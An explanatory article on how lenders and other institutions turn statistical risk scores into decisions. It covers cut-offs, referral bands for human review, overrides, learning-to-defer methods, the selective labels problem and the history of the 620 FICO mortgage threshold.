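# Automated Scores and Human Discretion in Institutional Decisions

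## How a score becomes a decision

Banks, courts, public agencies and insurers use statistical models to score people. A score is a number that usually represents the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower defaulting (failing to repay), a defendant missing a court date or a policyholder making a claim. Scoring is cheap, fast and consistent, which matters to an institution with many cases. Ally, the largest bank in American car finance, decided 15.5 million applications in 2025, or more than 42,000 a day, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

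A score affects the person it describes only when an institution attaches a consequence to it, and these consequences vary a good deal. A lender may automatically refuse applicants with low scores, use the scores to choose which files a person should read, or show them to a loan officer who is free to disagree. Discretion is the freedom staff have, by rule and in practice, to reach a different outcome from the model's. Lending has the longest and fullest record of how scores and discretion fit together, so the steps are easiest to see in a loan decision.

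### One application, from data to outcome

Suppose someone asks an online lender for $10,000 over three years. The lender collects the application form, buys a report from a credit bureau (a company that compiles people's borrowing records) and checks the applicant's identity and income. It then applies its knockout rules, which are fixed criteria that need no model. The lender automatically refuses any applicant who fails one, such as someone under the legal age for borrowing, regardless of their score or the rest of the application.

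If the applicant clears the rules, the model produces a score. The firm Fair Isaac began making scorecards in the 1950s, and *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of them, describes the scorecard as a device for assigning odds of default. Newer models use far more data and give a more detailed forecast. Upstart, an American company that supplies lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, says its personal-loan model draws on over 2,500 variables and 104 million past monthly repayment events. For each applicant, the model estimates the chance of default, or of early repayment, in every month of the loan.

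Suppose the model puts this applicant's chance of default at 8%, which is odds of 11.5 to 1 in favour of repayment. The prediction ends there. Whether 8% is good enough depends on the interest rate, on what the lender pays for its own money and on how much loss it can stand, and none of those are facts about the applicant. The lender settles the matter with a cut-off: the score at which its treatment of a case changes, for example from refusal to approval. Write *p* for the predicted probability of default and *c* for the cut-off. The simplest policy is then

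approve if *p* ≤ *c*, refuse if *p* > *c*.

A lender with *c* at 10% approves this applicant. A lender with *c* at 6% refuses. Both have the same prediction in front of them, and either could reverse its answer tomorrow by moving *c*, without anyone touching the model. (Lenders usually choose *c* by weighing the income from loans that people repay against the losses from loans that they don't.)

Upstart and its partner lenders divide prediction and decision between separate companies, which makes the two unusually easy to tell apart. Upstart supplies the model, while the lenders, by its account, "retain complete control over their credit policy". The banks do have that control, but they mostly exercise it in advance, by setting limits once that software then applies to every later applicant. One firm may soon do both jobs. Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*,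 reports that Upstart, which has applied for a national bank charter, expects its own bank to become the primary originator of its loans and displace the partner banks that are now the lenders of record. Someone would still have to choose the cut-offs, but outsiders would find it harder to distinguish the forecast from the policy.

Many lenders use two cut-offs and send cases that score between them, in the referral band, to a person. If a lender approves everyone at 6% or below and refuses everyone above 10%, an applicant at 8% goes to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications. Suppose the underwriter finds that the late payments behind the mediocre score all date from one illness, that the medical papers are in order and that the applicant has recovered. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, uses much the same example in an article on mortgage scoring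 for the Boston Fed. He argues that a model can't take account of such a circumstance because past data contain too few cases like it, or because somebody has to interpret it. Knowledge about a case that is hard to record as data, such as the explanation for a past debt, is usually called soft information.

Suppose the lender has a single cut-off at 6% and the underwriter approves the loan anyway. That is an override, a human decision that departs from what the score and cut-off indicate. An override is low-side if staff approve an applicant whose score fails the cut-off, and high-side if they refuse one whose score passes. An underwriter might make a high-side override after learning that an applicant with an excellent score lost their job last week. Staff can also offer a smaller loan or a higher rate, which lenders call a counteroffer.

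### The main arrangements

Institutions combine these parts in a handful of ways. The table sets them out roughly in order of how much the model settles.

| Arrangement | What the score does | What staff can change |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval and refusal | Together with the knockout rules, fixes every outcome | Nothing, unless the applicant complains or appeals |
| Automatic approval, refusals reviewed | Approves everyone who passes; marks the rest for refusal | Can turn a refusal into an approval (a low-side override) |
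| Referral band | Approves at the top, refuses at the bottom | Decide every case in the middle |
| Recommendation | Proposes an outcome for each case | Can reject the proposal in either direction |
| One item in a file | Proposes nothing; sits beside the other evidence | Decide every case, giving the score what weight they like |

The order is only rough, because the details can matter more than the type. A lender that refers 2% of applicants to its staff leaves them less to do than one whose staff carefully review every refusal. When staff accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the process may be close to automatic refusal, with staff only signing off, or the recommendations may simply be good. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which.

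A second review of refused applications can leave staff more or less discretion, depending on how it is set up. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects statements from lenders, researchers and advocates. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage describes the usual version, in which staff consider whether applicants who would be refused on the score alone have other strengths that outweigh it. Fifth Third Bank ran a narrower scheme. Every week, a committee with members from the mortgage business, compliance and community affairs reviewed all the mortgage applications from minority applicants that the bank had refused. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of nonprofits and public agencies, doubted that such reviews did much. He said they could look "more theoretical than real", merely confirming the first refusal.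 This is an advocate's impression, not a count, but a bank can easily check it by recording how many refusals its reviewers reverse.

The explanation that an institution owes to someone it has turned away changes down the table, as does the workload. When a lender refuses applicants automatically, the honest explanation is the score and the cut-off, so the model must be accurate and the lender must be able to defend relying on it. When the score is one item in a file, a loan officer has to give reasons, and the model accounts for only some of them. A model's normative weight is the extent to which its output serves as the reason for an outcome, and so how much justification the model needs. The same model, with the same error rate, can have a great deal of normative weight at one lender and very little at another.

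### Longhofer's yes, no and maybe

Longhofer thinks people misuse the word "override" when they talk about mortgages, and he bases his argument on the purpose of a score. He starts with how underwriters worked before they had models. A lender would publish its requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income or a maximum number of late payments. It approved everyone who met them and many people who didn't, so its real minimum standard must have been lower than the stated one. The stated requirements mainly served to separate the easy applications from the ones that needed thought.

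A mortgage score, he argues, does the same sorting, only faster and better. It produces three groups:

- **Yes.** Lenders approve almost all of these applications. When they do refuse one, it is usually because the facts have changed since the applicant applied.
- **No.** The risk is plainly too great. The group is small, since people in that position rarely get as far as completing an application, and lenders generally give even these files another look.
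- **Maybe.** This is everyone else, and Longhofer calls the group vast. An underwriter has to judge whether an applicant's strengths make up for the shortfall, or whether some circumstance explains it.

A "maybe" from the scoring model is not a decision, so an underwriter who reviews the application and approves it is not overriding the model. Longhofer writes in the Boston Fed article that the review supplies a decision "that the scoring model explicitly recognized it could not make".

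He contrasts this with credit cards and other personal loans, where, he writes, the bureau's score is often the only thing a lender considers and departures from the cut-off are relatively rare. The cut-off is then the decision, and lending to someone below it really is an override. Stein's statement in the San Francisco Fed collection gives an example. In early 1996 it became known that Lawrence Lindsey, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, had been refused a Toys "R" Us credit card because his score was too low, apparently because of too many credit inquiries. If his application had gone into a "maybe" pile for an underwriter to review, the underwriter would presumably have noticed his occupation.

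Longhofer also argues that the model changes which files need an underwriter's judgment. Underwriters used to face two kinds of difficult file. Marginal files required them to weigh strengths against weaknesses, such as housing costs of only 20% of income against total debts that take 45%. Irregular files had a feature too rare for the data or lacked a figure the model needs. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of mortgages can settle the marginal files, and it moves many of them into the "yes" group. People still decide the irregular ones. If a lender ended human review, he argues, it would have to either refuse the whole "maybe" group or lower the bar for a "yes" and charge all its borrowers more to cover the extra defaults. He expects lower-income applicants to fare worst either way.

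This is a persuasive account of how mortgage scoring was designed, but whether it describes a particular lender depends on what happens to a "maybe" if nobody acts on it. If the file stays open until an underwriter decides, Longhofer is right and there is nothing to override. If the lender will send a refusal unless somebody steps in, the model and the cut-off have already produced a "no", even if the lender calls it a "maybe". LaCour-Little wrote about the same kind of loan for the same collection, but the second review at Wells Fargo described there fits the latter case better. Longhofer himself names two pressures that push a "maybe" towards a "no". Review takes effort, and the investors who buy mortgages from lenders may not want a loan that the model originally "rejected".

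The label also affects the figures. A lender that treats every file below the top group as a referral will report hardly any overrides, and a competitor that makes identical loans under a single cut-off may report thousands. An override rate means little until one knows which outcome the lender had attached to the score beforehand. (Laws on automated decisions draw their own lines here, and not always in the same place.)

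### The spread of automated underwriting

Credit scoring came to mortgages late. By Poon's account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises that buy home loans from lenders, adopted the FICO score for mortgage underwriting in 1995. Lenders had by then used Fair Isaac's scorecards for decades, and the credit bureaus had sold ready-made scores for some years. The two companies' automated underwriting programs, Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, then made scoring routine in the industry. Lenders that hoped to sell their loans had an obvious reason to care how these programs evaluated those loans. In 2003 Dan Immergluck, a researcher at Grand Valley State University and a critic of the practice, called credit scoring in mortgage lending "now-ubiquitous" in the San Francisco Fed collection.

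Poon reports that during the housing boom, mortgage brokers began blaming FICO when a buyer was turned down. The score became the public reason for the refusal, although lenders and loan buyers had decided what a given score would lead to. California passed a disclosure law in 2000 and federal rules looked likely to follow, so Fair Isaac launched a website where people could pay to see their own scores.

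Some lenders now publish how many of their loans are processed without staff. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, reports that 91% of loans were fully automated in the second quarter of 2026, against 92% a year earlier. OppFi (2026), which arranges loans through partner banks for people whom mainstream lenders tend to turn away, reported that 79% of the loans approved in 2025 were decided without a loan processor or underwriter, up from 76% in 2024. Lenders evidently don't reserve automatic approval for borrowers who are almost sure to repay, since OppFi's net write-offs came to 49% of average balances in 2025 and its loans yielded 133% on average.

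OppFi's percentage is based on who made the decision, whereas Upstart counts a loan as automated only if it required no involvement by Upstart's employees from the first rate request to the final funding. The 91% therefore excludes a personal loan if an employee checked a payslip, even if nobody questioned the score. On that reading, the model determines more than 91% of approvals. But Upstart counts only its own employees, so a loan could be called automated even if a partner bank's staff worked on it. For car loans and home equity lines (credit secured on a house), Upstart counts involvement only up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the loan is funded.

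The type of loan matters too. StockStory's *UPST Q3 Deep Dive* (2025), a market commentary and so a weaker source than a filing, put instant approvals for Upstart's home equity lines at 20%. Upstart's overall figure mainly reflects unsecured loans, which make up most of its business. Longhofer's contrast between personal credit and lending against a house still seems to hold, even though a model with 2,500 variables has replaced the single bureau score he had in mind.

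Both companies also calculate their published percentages as shares of loans made or approved, which leaves out refusals. A lender's percentage would be the same whether software refused every failing applicant in a second or an underwriter spent an hour reading each of those files. Refusals matter more than approvals for judging how far a model decides. The closest available clue is Upstart's conversion rate, the share of rate inquiries that became loans, which was 19.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The other inquiries came from both applicants whom lenders refused and people who saw an offer and didn't take it. Upstart plans to stop reporting the rate in 2027.

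## Setting cut-offs and choosing which cases a person reviews

A lender can work out a cut-off from two sums of money. Take the $10,000 loan again, and suppose the lender makes $600 if the borrower repays and loses $5,400 if the borrower defaults. (The loss is smaller than the loan because most defaulters make some payments first, and the lender recovers part of the rest.) If an applicant's probability of default is *p*, an approval brings in, on average,

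600(1 − *p*) − 5,400*p* = 600 − 6,000*p*

and a refusal brings in nothing. Approval therefore pays when *p* is below 600/6,000, or 10%. An applicant at 8% is worth $120 to the lender on average, and an applicant at 12% costs it $120.

With a profit of *G* and a loss of *L*, the break-even point is *G*/(*G* + *L*), so two lenders with the same model can sensibly choose very different cut-offs. A lender that charged enough to make $2,400 on each repaid loan, with the same loss on a default, would break even at about 31%. This is how a company like OppFi can afford so many defaults. This calculation assumes that *p* is fixed for each applicant, but a higher interest rate may itself push some borrowers into default.

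A cut-off can also come from a limited budget, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper on automated decisions in public and private institutions. A housing agency with 200 places might offer them to the 200 people with the highest scores for need. Its cut-off then changes with the number of applicants, and the person ranked 201st may need a home just as badly.

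The lender's calculation also depends on calibration, meaning that about 8 in every 100 applicants with a score of 8% default. If 12 in 100 do, the lender loses money on people it expected to profit from, even if the model ranks applicants by risk very well.

### When a review pays for itself

Now give the lender a reviewer who costs $30 per case, approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and refuses 50% of those who would default. A case that goes to this reviewer brings in, on average,

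0.9 × 600(1 − *p*) − 0.5 × 5,400*p* − 30 = 510 − 3,240*p*.

Review is better than automatic approval when 510 − 3,240*p* is more than 600 − 6,000*p*, which means *p* is above 90/2,760, or about 3.3%. It is better than automatic refusal when 510 − 3,240*p* is more than zero, which means *p* is below 510/3,240, or about 15.7%. These two cut-offs replace the single one at 10%, and a person reviews the cases between them.

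| Probability of default | Approve automatically | Refuse automatically | Send to the reviewer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $480 | $0 | $445 | Approve |
| 5% | $300 | $0 | $348 | Review |
| 8% | $120 | $0 | $251 | Review |
| 10% | $0 | $0 | $186 | Review |
| 14% | −$240 | $0 | $56 | Review |
| 18% | −$480 | $0 | −$73 | Refuse |

Paying to review applicants at 14% can make sense even though they are well past break-even. Out of 100 such people, the reviewer would approve about 77 of the 86 who would repay and 7 of the 14 who would default. The default rate among the approved loans is then 8.3%, and the lender makes a profit on them.

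Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can tell good applicants from bad ones with the same score. Suppose the reviewer approves 70% of each group at a given score. Review then brings in 0.7 × (600 − 6,000*p*) − 30. The lender would do better to approve everybody when *p* is below 10% and to refuse everybody when it is above 10%. The same is true of any other approval rate, because approving both groups at the same rate amounts to mixing automatic approval with automatic refusal, and a mixture can't earn more than the better of the two. No band of scores would then be worth reviewing, even if the reviewer worked for free.

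Review gains most at the break-even point, where it is worth $540 times the gap between the reviewer's approval rates for good and bad applicants, minus the $30 cost of the review. If the reviewer approves 90% of good applicants and 50% of bad ones, the gap is 40 points and review is worth $216 − $30 = $186, as in the table. No case is worth referring unless the gap exceeds 30/540, or about 5.6 points. A weaker reviewer who approves 90% of good applicants and 80% of bad ones has a gap of 10 points, so some cases are still worth referring, but the band shrinks to between 7.9% and 10.5%.

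A lender can easily misjudge this skill. An underwriter who works from the same credit report as the model may be right about most applicants overall and still have nothing to add about two people at 8%. Measured across the whole pool, that underwriter looks excellent. (How well real loan officers do is an empirical matter, and the findings are mixed.)

The width of the band also depends on staff time. If the reviewers can read only 200 of the 500 files in the band, reading one file means leaving another unread, so the true cost of a review is more than $30. The lender should keep the files where review gains most, roughly those nearest 10%. Raising the cost in the formula to $100, for example, narrows the band to between 5.8% and 13.6%. Some recent designs adjust for workload as the day goes on. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of referring a case depends on how busy the experts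 already are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the work already done and sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to people.

### Referring by type of case

The band above is set as if the reviewer were equally good with every kind of file. Computer scientists have studied what to do when that is false, building on an older method called rejection learning, which dates from a 1970 paper by Chow. "Rejection" here means that the model abstains from making a prediction when it isn't confident enough, not that anyone refuses the applicant. The designer sets a fixed penalty for each abstention so that the model doesn't abstain all the time.

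Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a fixed penalty ignores who gets the case next. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole process. Write *s* = 1 if the case goes to a person and *s* = 0 if the model decides. The loss to minimise, added up over all cases, is

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss).

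Rejection learning uses the same formula but replaces the person's loss with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that rejection learning is the special case in which the person does equally well on every example.

They illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Rejection learning would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The same might apply to a lender's self-employed applicants. Their irregular income makes the model's predictions less certain, but referring them helps only if the underwriters assess business accounts more accurately than the model does. Referring a file can also make sense when the model's confidence is fairly high, if underwriters are very good with files of that type.

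The simplest version in *Predict Responsibly* is a referral band. It puts two thresholds on an existing model's score and passes every case between them to a person. The fuller version also lets the choice depend on the applicant's other details. In the loan example, each type of applicant gets its own band, with its own figures in place of 90% and 50%. The method can also send fewer members of a group to a reviewer who is biased against that group.

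Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the predictor and the rule for deferring together, using samples of an expert's past decisions. The predictor can then specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, think this unwise in practice, because if half the reviewers are off sick, the model has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

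Alves and colleagues also criticize most earlier methods for treating all errors as equally costly, ignoring how much work each person can do, and needing every expert's opinion on every past case, which hardly any institution has. Their system needs only one opinion per case. One model estimates the outcome, and a second estimates how likely each reviewer is to get a given case right. A scheduling program then assigns the cases to minimize the total cost of errors within each person's workload limit. In tests on fraud detection, the system cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

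However, the nine analysts in those tests were simulated, as were the decision-makers in the experiments by Madras and colleagues. The results show that the methods work when reviewers have stable weaknesses that a program can learn. A lender would have to check its own records to see whether its underwriters have such weaknesses.

A referral band also misses cases that are unlike the data the model learned from. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) calls this novelty and distinguishes it from ambiguity, where a case lies close to the line between two predictions. Someone who arrived from abroad four months ago may get a score of 2%, far from the cut-off, based on almost no data. Such cases are Longhofer's irregular files, and a lender that wants people to read them needs a separate trigger, such as a short credit history or a missing figure.

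A crisis can make nearly every case novel at once. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car lenders that rely more on automation above certain credit scores. Before the pandemic, loans near those thresholds performed about equally well whether software or a person had approved them. After the pandemic began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Lenders that used both methods moved only a modest amount of work to their underwriters, because the existing staff had no time to spare and hiring was slow. A lender that plans to widen the band of scores that people review in a crisis needs enough underwriters beforehand.

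### Whether the reviewer knows more, and who must decide

Before tuning a band, an institution has to know whether its staff have information that the model lacks, and whether a person must make the final decision regardless. Liu and colleagues discuss both questions, and for the first they describe a statistical test by Alur and others. The test checks whether a reviewer's predictions still correlate with outcomes among applicants whose recorded data are the same. If the applicants the reviewer thought riskier did default more often, the reviewer probably knew something that the data didn't contain. If there is no such correlation, the test provides no evidence that the reviewer did.

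They also describe how to calculate the most that combining the model's predictions with the reviewer's could add. It is the difference between how well an ideal decision-maker would do, seeing both predictions and knowing how reliable each is in each kind of case, and how well someone would do by following whichever of the two is better overall. The calculation needs independent judgements of the same cases, so a lender would have to ask its reviewers to assess a sample before they see any scores. Individual outcomes are a poor guide to whether a decision was right, because a reviewer who approves someone with a 5% chance of default may have decided correctly even if that person defaults.

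Liu and colleagues separate systems in which a formula turns the score into a decision from those in which a person decides after seeing the score, as judges do when they choose whether to hold a defendant before trial. If staff have no extra information and nobody requires a human decision, the institution should leave them out, as in the loan example. If they have no extra information but a person must decide anyway, the institution has to keep the review but can still choose what the person sees. Underwriters may also have useful information without needing to make the final decision. In that case, the lender can ask them to record what they learn, such as the reason for a past debt, and use it as data for the model.

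### Withholding an uncertain prediction or showing it with a warning

When a case reaches a person because the model is unsure, the institution can hide the prediction or show it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls hiding it selective abstention and showing it selective friction. Under abstention, the reviewer sees no prediction if its uncertainty is above a set level. Under friction, the reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

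The usual argument for hiding the prediction is automation bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to a model's output even when it is wrong. Sargeant and colleagues accept that this happens, but they doubt that unaided judgement is any better in the difficult cases, because the officer is also uncertain about the outcome. They worry more that abstention would treat some groups worse than others. People from groups that lenders have served badly often have thin or patchy credit records, so the model's predictions for them are less certain. Abstention would then send them to slower decisions that vary from one officer to the next, while everybody else gets a quick and consistent answer. Poor calibration can make this worse, since a model that is accurate overall can still give inaccurate uncertainty estimates for one group.

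They conclude that friction is the safer choice under British discrimination law because it leaves the prediction available to everyone, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. People often misread information about uncertainty, and a flag that appears on every third file will soon get little attention. One middle course, also a deliberate pause, is to delay the prediction until the reviewer has looked at the file.

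Their way of measuring uncertainty suits lending badly, though. They use entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at a probability of 50%. In the lender example, the hard decisions are around a 10% chance of default, where entropy is only 0.47. An entropy threshold low enough to flag an applicant at 10% would also flag everyone up to 90%, including applicants with an 80% chance of default, who are easy to reject. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, the institution should flag cases by their distance from its own break-even point or by how uncertain the estimate is.

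### Knockout rules

Knockout rules apply before cut-offs and selection for review, so no one reviews an applicant who fails a knockout rule. This is right for a legal requirement such as a minimum age, because no score could change the decision.

Other knockout rules stand in for a prediction. A lender might refuse everyone with an income below $20,000 because such applicants default 14% of the time on average. Some of them may have only a 5% chance of default, and approving one of these would bring in $300. The model could have picked them out by using other facts that the rule ignores. The rule is easy to explain, and it saves the lender the cost of a credit report for someone it would refuse anyway. But a designer should check whether each rule reflects a real bar to approval or only a tendency. If it is only a tendency, the fact can go into the model instead. Rules based on a personal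 status, such as the student lender Earnest's rule on immigration status, need particular care.

The mortgage buyer Fannie Mae's underwriting software used to check that applicants' credit score was at least 620 before it assessed their risk. A flow chart in *Credit score eligibility in Desktop Underwriter (DU) for multiple borrowers* shows this order, and the risk assessment that followed did not use the credit score. A couple with a score of 615 therefore failed the first check, even if they had large savings and a small loan.

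### The 620 line in American mortgages

A FICO score of 620 has a long history as a cut-off and is probably the most closely studied one in lending. Nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800 on the FICO scale, and a higher score means a lower risk. Outside institutions set the cut-off, and individual lenders then had to work with it.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) used the 620 cut-off to study the boom before the financial crisis, when lenders sold most of their riskier mortgages to be bundled into securities for investors. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost identical, but by this account investors were more willing to buy loans above the cut-off. Among loans with little proof of income, the study found more than twice as many securitised loans just above 620 as just below it. The loans above the cut-off also defaulted more often within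 two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points against an average of 5%, although the borrowers had slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders took less care over loans they expected to sell.

Keys and colleagues had some evidence for this. Loans with full paperwork showed no significant difference in defaults at their own threshold of 600, as one would expect if lenders had mainly been less careful about soft information. The pattern at 620 also faded while New Jersey and Georgia enforced strict laws against predatory lending, which they believed had made loans harder to sell, and returned after the states repealed those laws.

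In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman offer the simpler explanation that lenders took less care above 620 because they had instructions to. In 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter that set out three levels of review. Borrowers above 660 needed a basic check, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built the thresholds into their software. The software either approved a loan or referred it to an underwriter, and never recommended a refusal. It was noticeably more likely to refer a borrower at 619 than one at 620.

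Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders kept, which the main data of Keys and colleagues lacked. For ordinary-sized loans made between 2003 and 2007, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a score of 620, from a base of 23.2%. The share of loans that lenders sold hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. The same was true at 660, where the default rate rose by 2.1 points. Among very large mortgages, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't buy, the number of loans rose from 1,530 at 619 to 3,238 at 620.

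Keys and colleagues replied that these figures mixed the separate markets for loans sold to the two companies and loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the ordinary-sized loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later used data on both sold and kept loans and still found that securitisation had affected how lenders screened risky borrowers with little paperwork.

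The letters are strong evidence for Bubb and Kaufman because they list the scores and what lenders must do at each one. If lenders had orders to check less above 620, the jump in defaults there can't be used to measure the effect of selling the loans, though selling them may still have done harm.

Both sides agree that lenders checked people below the line more carefully, which is the point that matters for designing a band. Bubb and Kaufman explain this with a model close to the loan example. An investigation has a fixed cost and catches some share of the people who would default, so the lender refuses people with the lowest scores, investigates those in the middle and approves those with the highest. They assume that investigation never turns away a good borrower. Under that assumption, the band in the loan example would widen to between 1.1% and 17.3%.

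A well-chosen review band therefore produces a jump in defaults at its edge. At the 3.3% edge in the original example, all applicants on the safer side get loans, and 3.3% of them default. On the riskier side, the reviewer approves only 89% of applicants, and 1.8% of those loans default. So applicants with better scores are approved more often and their loans default more often, as they did above 620. The edge is already in the right place, though a manager who saw this in a monthly report might want to move it. Reviewing one more applicant there would save $88 in losses, which equals the $58 in lost profit plus the $30 cost of the review.

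No single cut-off could suit every lender, however, because the cost of a review differs between them. Bubb and Kaufman call the 620 rule imperfect but useful, and suggest that tailoring it to each lender would have cost too much. Competition also favoured a shared cut-off. They repeat Poon's account of how Fannie Mae copied Freddie Mac's thresholds after being flooded with loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. An institution with a looser cut-off than its competitors attracts the applicants they refuse, so its applicants with a given score become riskier than the model predicts.

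### From a signal to look harder to a minimum, and back

At first 620 was not a minimum. Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that it had no minimum score, and that an underwriter could approve someone below 620 if other strengths made up for it. People still took 620 for a minimum. Keys and colleagues describe the rule as not lending below 620, although the two companies kept telling lenders that it did not mean this. According to Bubb and Kaufman, no score made a loan ineligible for Fannie Mae until 2008. After that there was a real minimum, which became the knockout rule in the flow chart.

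Fannie Mae has since dropped its 620 minimum credit score for most loans. Its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the requirement for new applications that go through its software from November 16, 2025, and left the decision to the software's own risk analysis. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). MPA's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025) reported that Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance director, called Fannie Mae's change a big deal for consumers but "small or nothing" for underwriting. A small effect on underwriting is plausible, since many people below 620 will fail the risk assessment too. The change helps only those who pass the assessment and had been excluded solely by the minimum score.

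Fannie Mae still sets a minimum credit score for loans that an underwriter assesses by hand. Its *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), in the version in force since November 4, 2026, requires a score of at least 620 if the interest rate is fixed and 640 if it can change. Loans that a federal agency insures or guarantees need 620. There are exceptions, including for borrowers with no score. Credit scores also still affect the price of a loan.

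In the 1990s, a score below 620 was the reason to bring in an underwriter, but now it usually prevents an underwriter from approving the loan without the software. A loan buyer might want this because it can inspect its own program but not the judgement of thousands of underwriters at other firms. However, an applicant with a low score and a good explanation now depends on software that may be unable to consider the explanation.

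### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Every figure in the loan example depends on knowing who repaid, but a lender learns this only about people it approved. This gap in the data is called the selective labels problem. Courts have it too, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date. In lending, statistical attempts to fill the gap are called reject inference.

Liu and colleagues say the data must have overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. A strict cut-off necessarily breaks this condition. If the lender has refused everyone above 15.7% for years, it has no recent evidence that applicants with a score of 18% default 18% of the time. The true figure could be 9%, and the lender would not find out that it was turning away profitable borrowers. Testing the model on approved borrowers doesn't help. Liu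 and colleagues cite research in which such tests gave a misleading picture of accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

Low-side overrides give the lender some repayment outcomes for applicants below the cut-off, but staff approved those applicants because they looked better than their scores. If they repay, the lender learns something about its staff's choices but very little about the applicants staff rejected.

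The direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. Suppose the lender randomly selects 500 applicants with a predicted default rate of 18%. If the model is right, each loan loses $480 on average and the test costs $240,000. The lender then knows the true default rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 18% from 9%. Closer to the break-even point, each loan loses less, but the lender needs a more precise estimate and therefore more loans. At 12%, the average loss is only $120 per loan, but estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 4,000 loans and costs $480,000.

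The same gap keeps the lender from measuring the reviewer's skill. Out of 1,000 applicants with a predicted default risk of 8%, the reviewer in the example would approve 868, of whom 40 would default, and refuse 132. The lender's records show those 40 defaults but not how many of the 132 would have defaulted. The example assumes 40, but the number would be about 6 if the reviewer had refused people at random and the model had overstated the risk. To find out, the lender has to approve a random sample of the 132 as well. If the reviewer is good, these loans would cost the lender about $1,200 each, but a few dozen should be enough to distinguish a default rate of about 30% from one of about 5%.

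Approving applicants at random puts borrowers at risk as well as the lender's money, since a default can damage someone's finances for years. The sample should exclude anyone the lender can't legally approve or who clearly couldn't afford the payments, and the loans can be small. The results then apply only to the people who remained eligible.

An institution can gather evidence more easily when it can't treat everyone at the edge of a cut-off alike. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend training. When there were too few places for everyone at the cut-off score, the programme chose at random who had to attend, so researchers could compare the two groups. A lender whose reviewers can read only half the files at the edge of the band can do the same by choosing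 those files at random.

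## Writing and checking a policy on overrides

An override sets aside the outcome that the lender had already assigned to a score. A lender that allows overrides needs written rules on who may make them, in which direction, on what grounds and with whose approval. It also needs a record of every override, or nobody can tell later whether they made money and whether staff granted them evenly.

Kevin Stein, in the San Francisco Fed collection, argued that only a few senior employees should have the authority to override scores, because the risk that applicants get different treatment grows with the number of people who can change a result. But a senior manager has rarely spoken to the applicant, and the underwriter who did usually knows the facts that might justify an override. A lender can have the underwriter propose the override and write down the grounds, and have a senior officer approve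 or reject it.

The second signature is worth requiring for high-side overrides as well as low-side ones, even though a bad low-side override loses the lender more money. In the loan example, the lender loses $5,400 when it approves someone who then defaults, and $600 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The $600 leaves out any harm to the applicant. A wrongful refusal also never shows up in the repayment records, as a bad approval eventually does, so the second signature may be the only check on it.

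The grounds take the most care to write. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, divided overrides into three types:

- **Policy overrides** follow a special rule that management has set for certain kinds of application.
- **Informational overrides** rest on something the model didn't have, such as large deposits at the bank.
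- **Intuitive overrides** rest on "gut feeling".

A policy override that covers every application of a certain kind is in effect a second cut-off, and the lender would do better to adopt and test it as one. Informational overrides are the main reason to allow overrides, provided the information is new to the model. If the model already uses years in the present job, an underwriter who approves someone for steady employment is counting the same fact twice. Intuition is the hardest reason to defend, although an experienced underwriter's hunch may reflect something real. A lender that permits overrides based on intuition should label them so that it can compare their results with the rest.

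A list of grounds for overrides also needs to show which matter most. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, includes among the warning signs of overly broad discretion several override criteria with no weighting, numerous rules that could lead underwriters to reverse the score's result, and frequent use of "other" as the reason.

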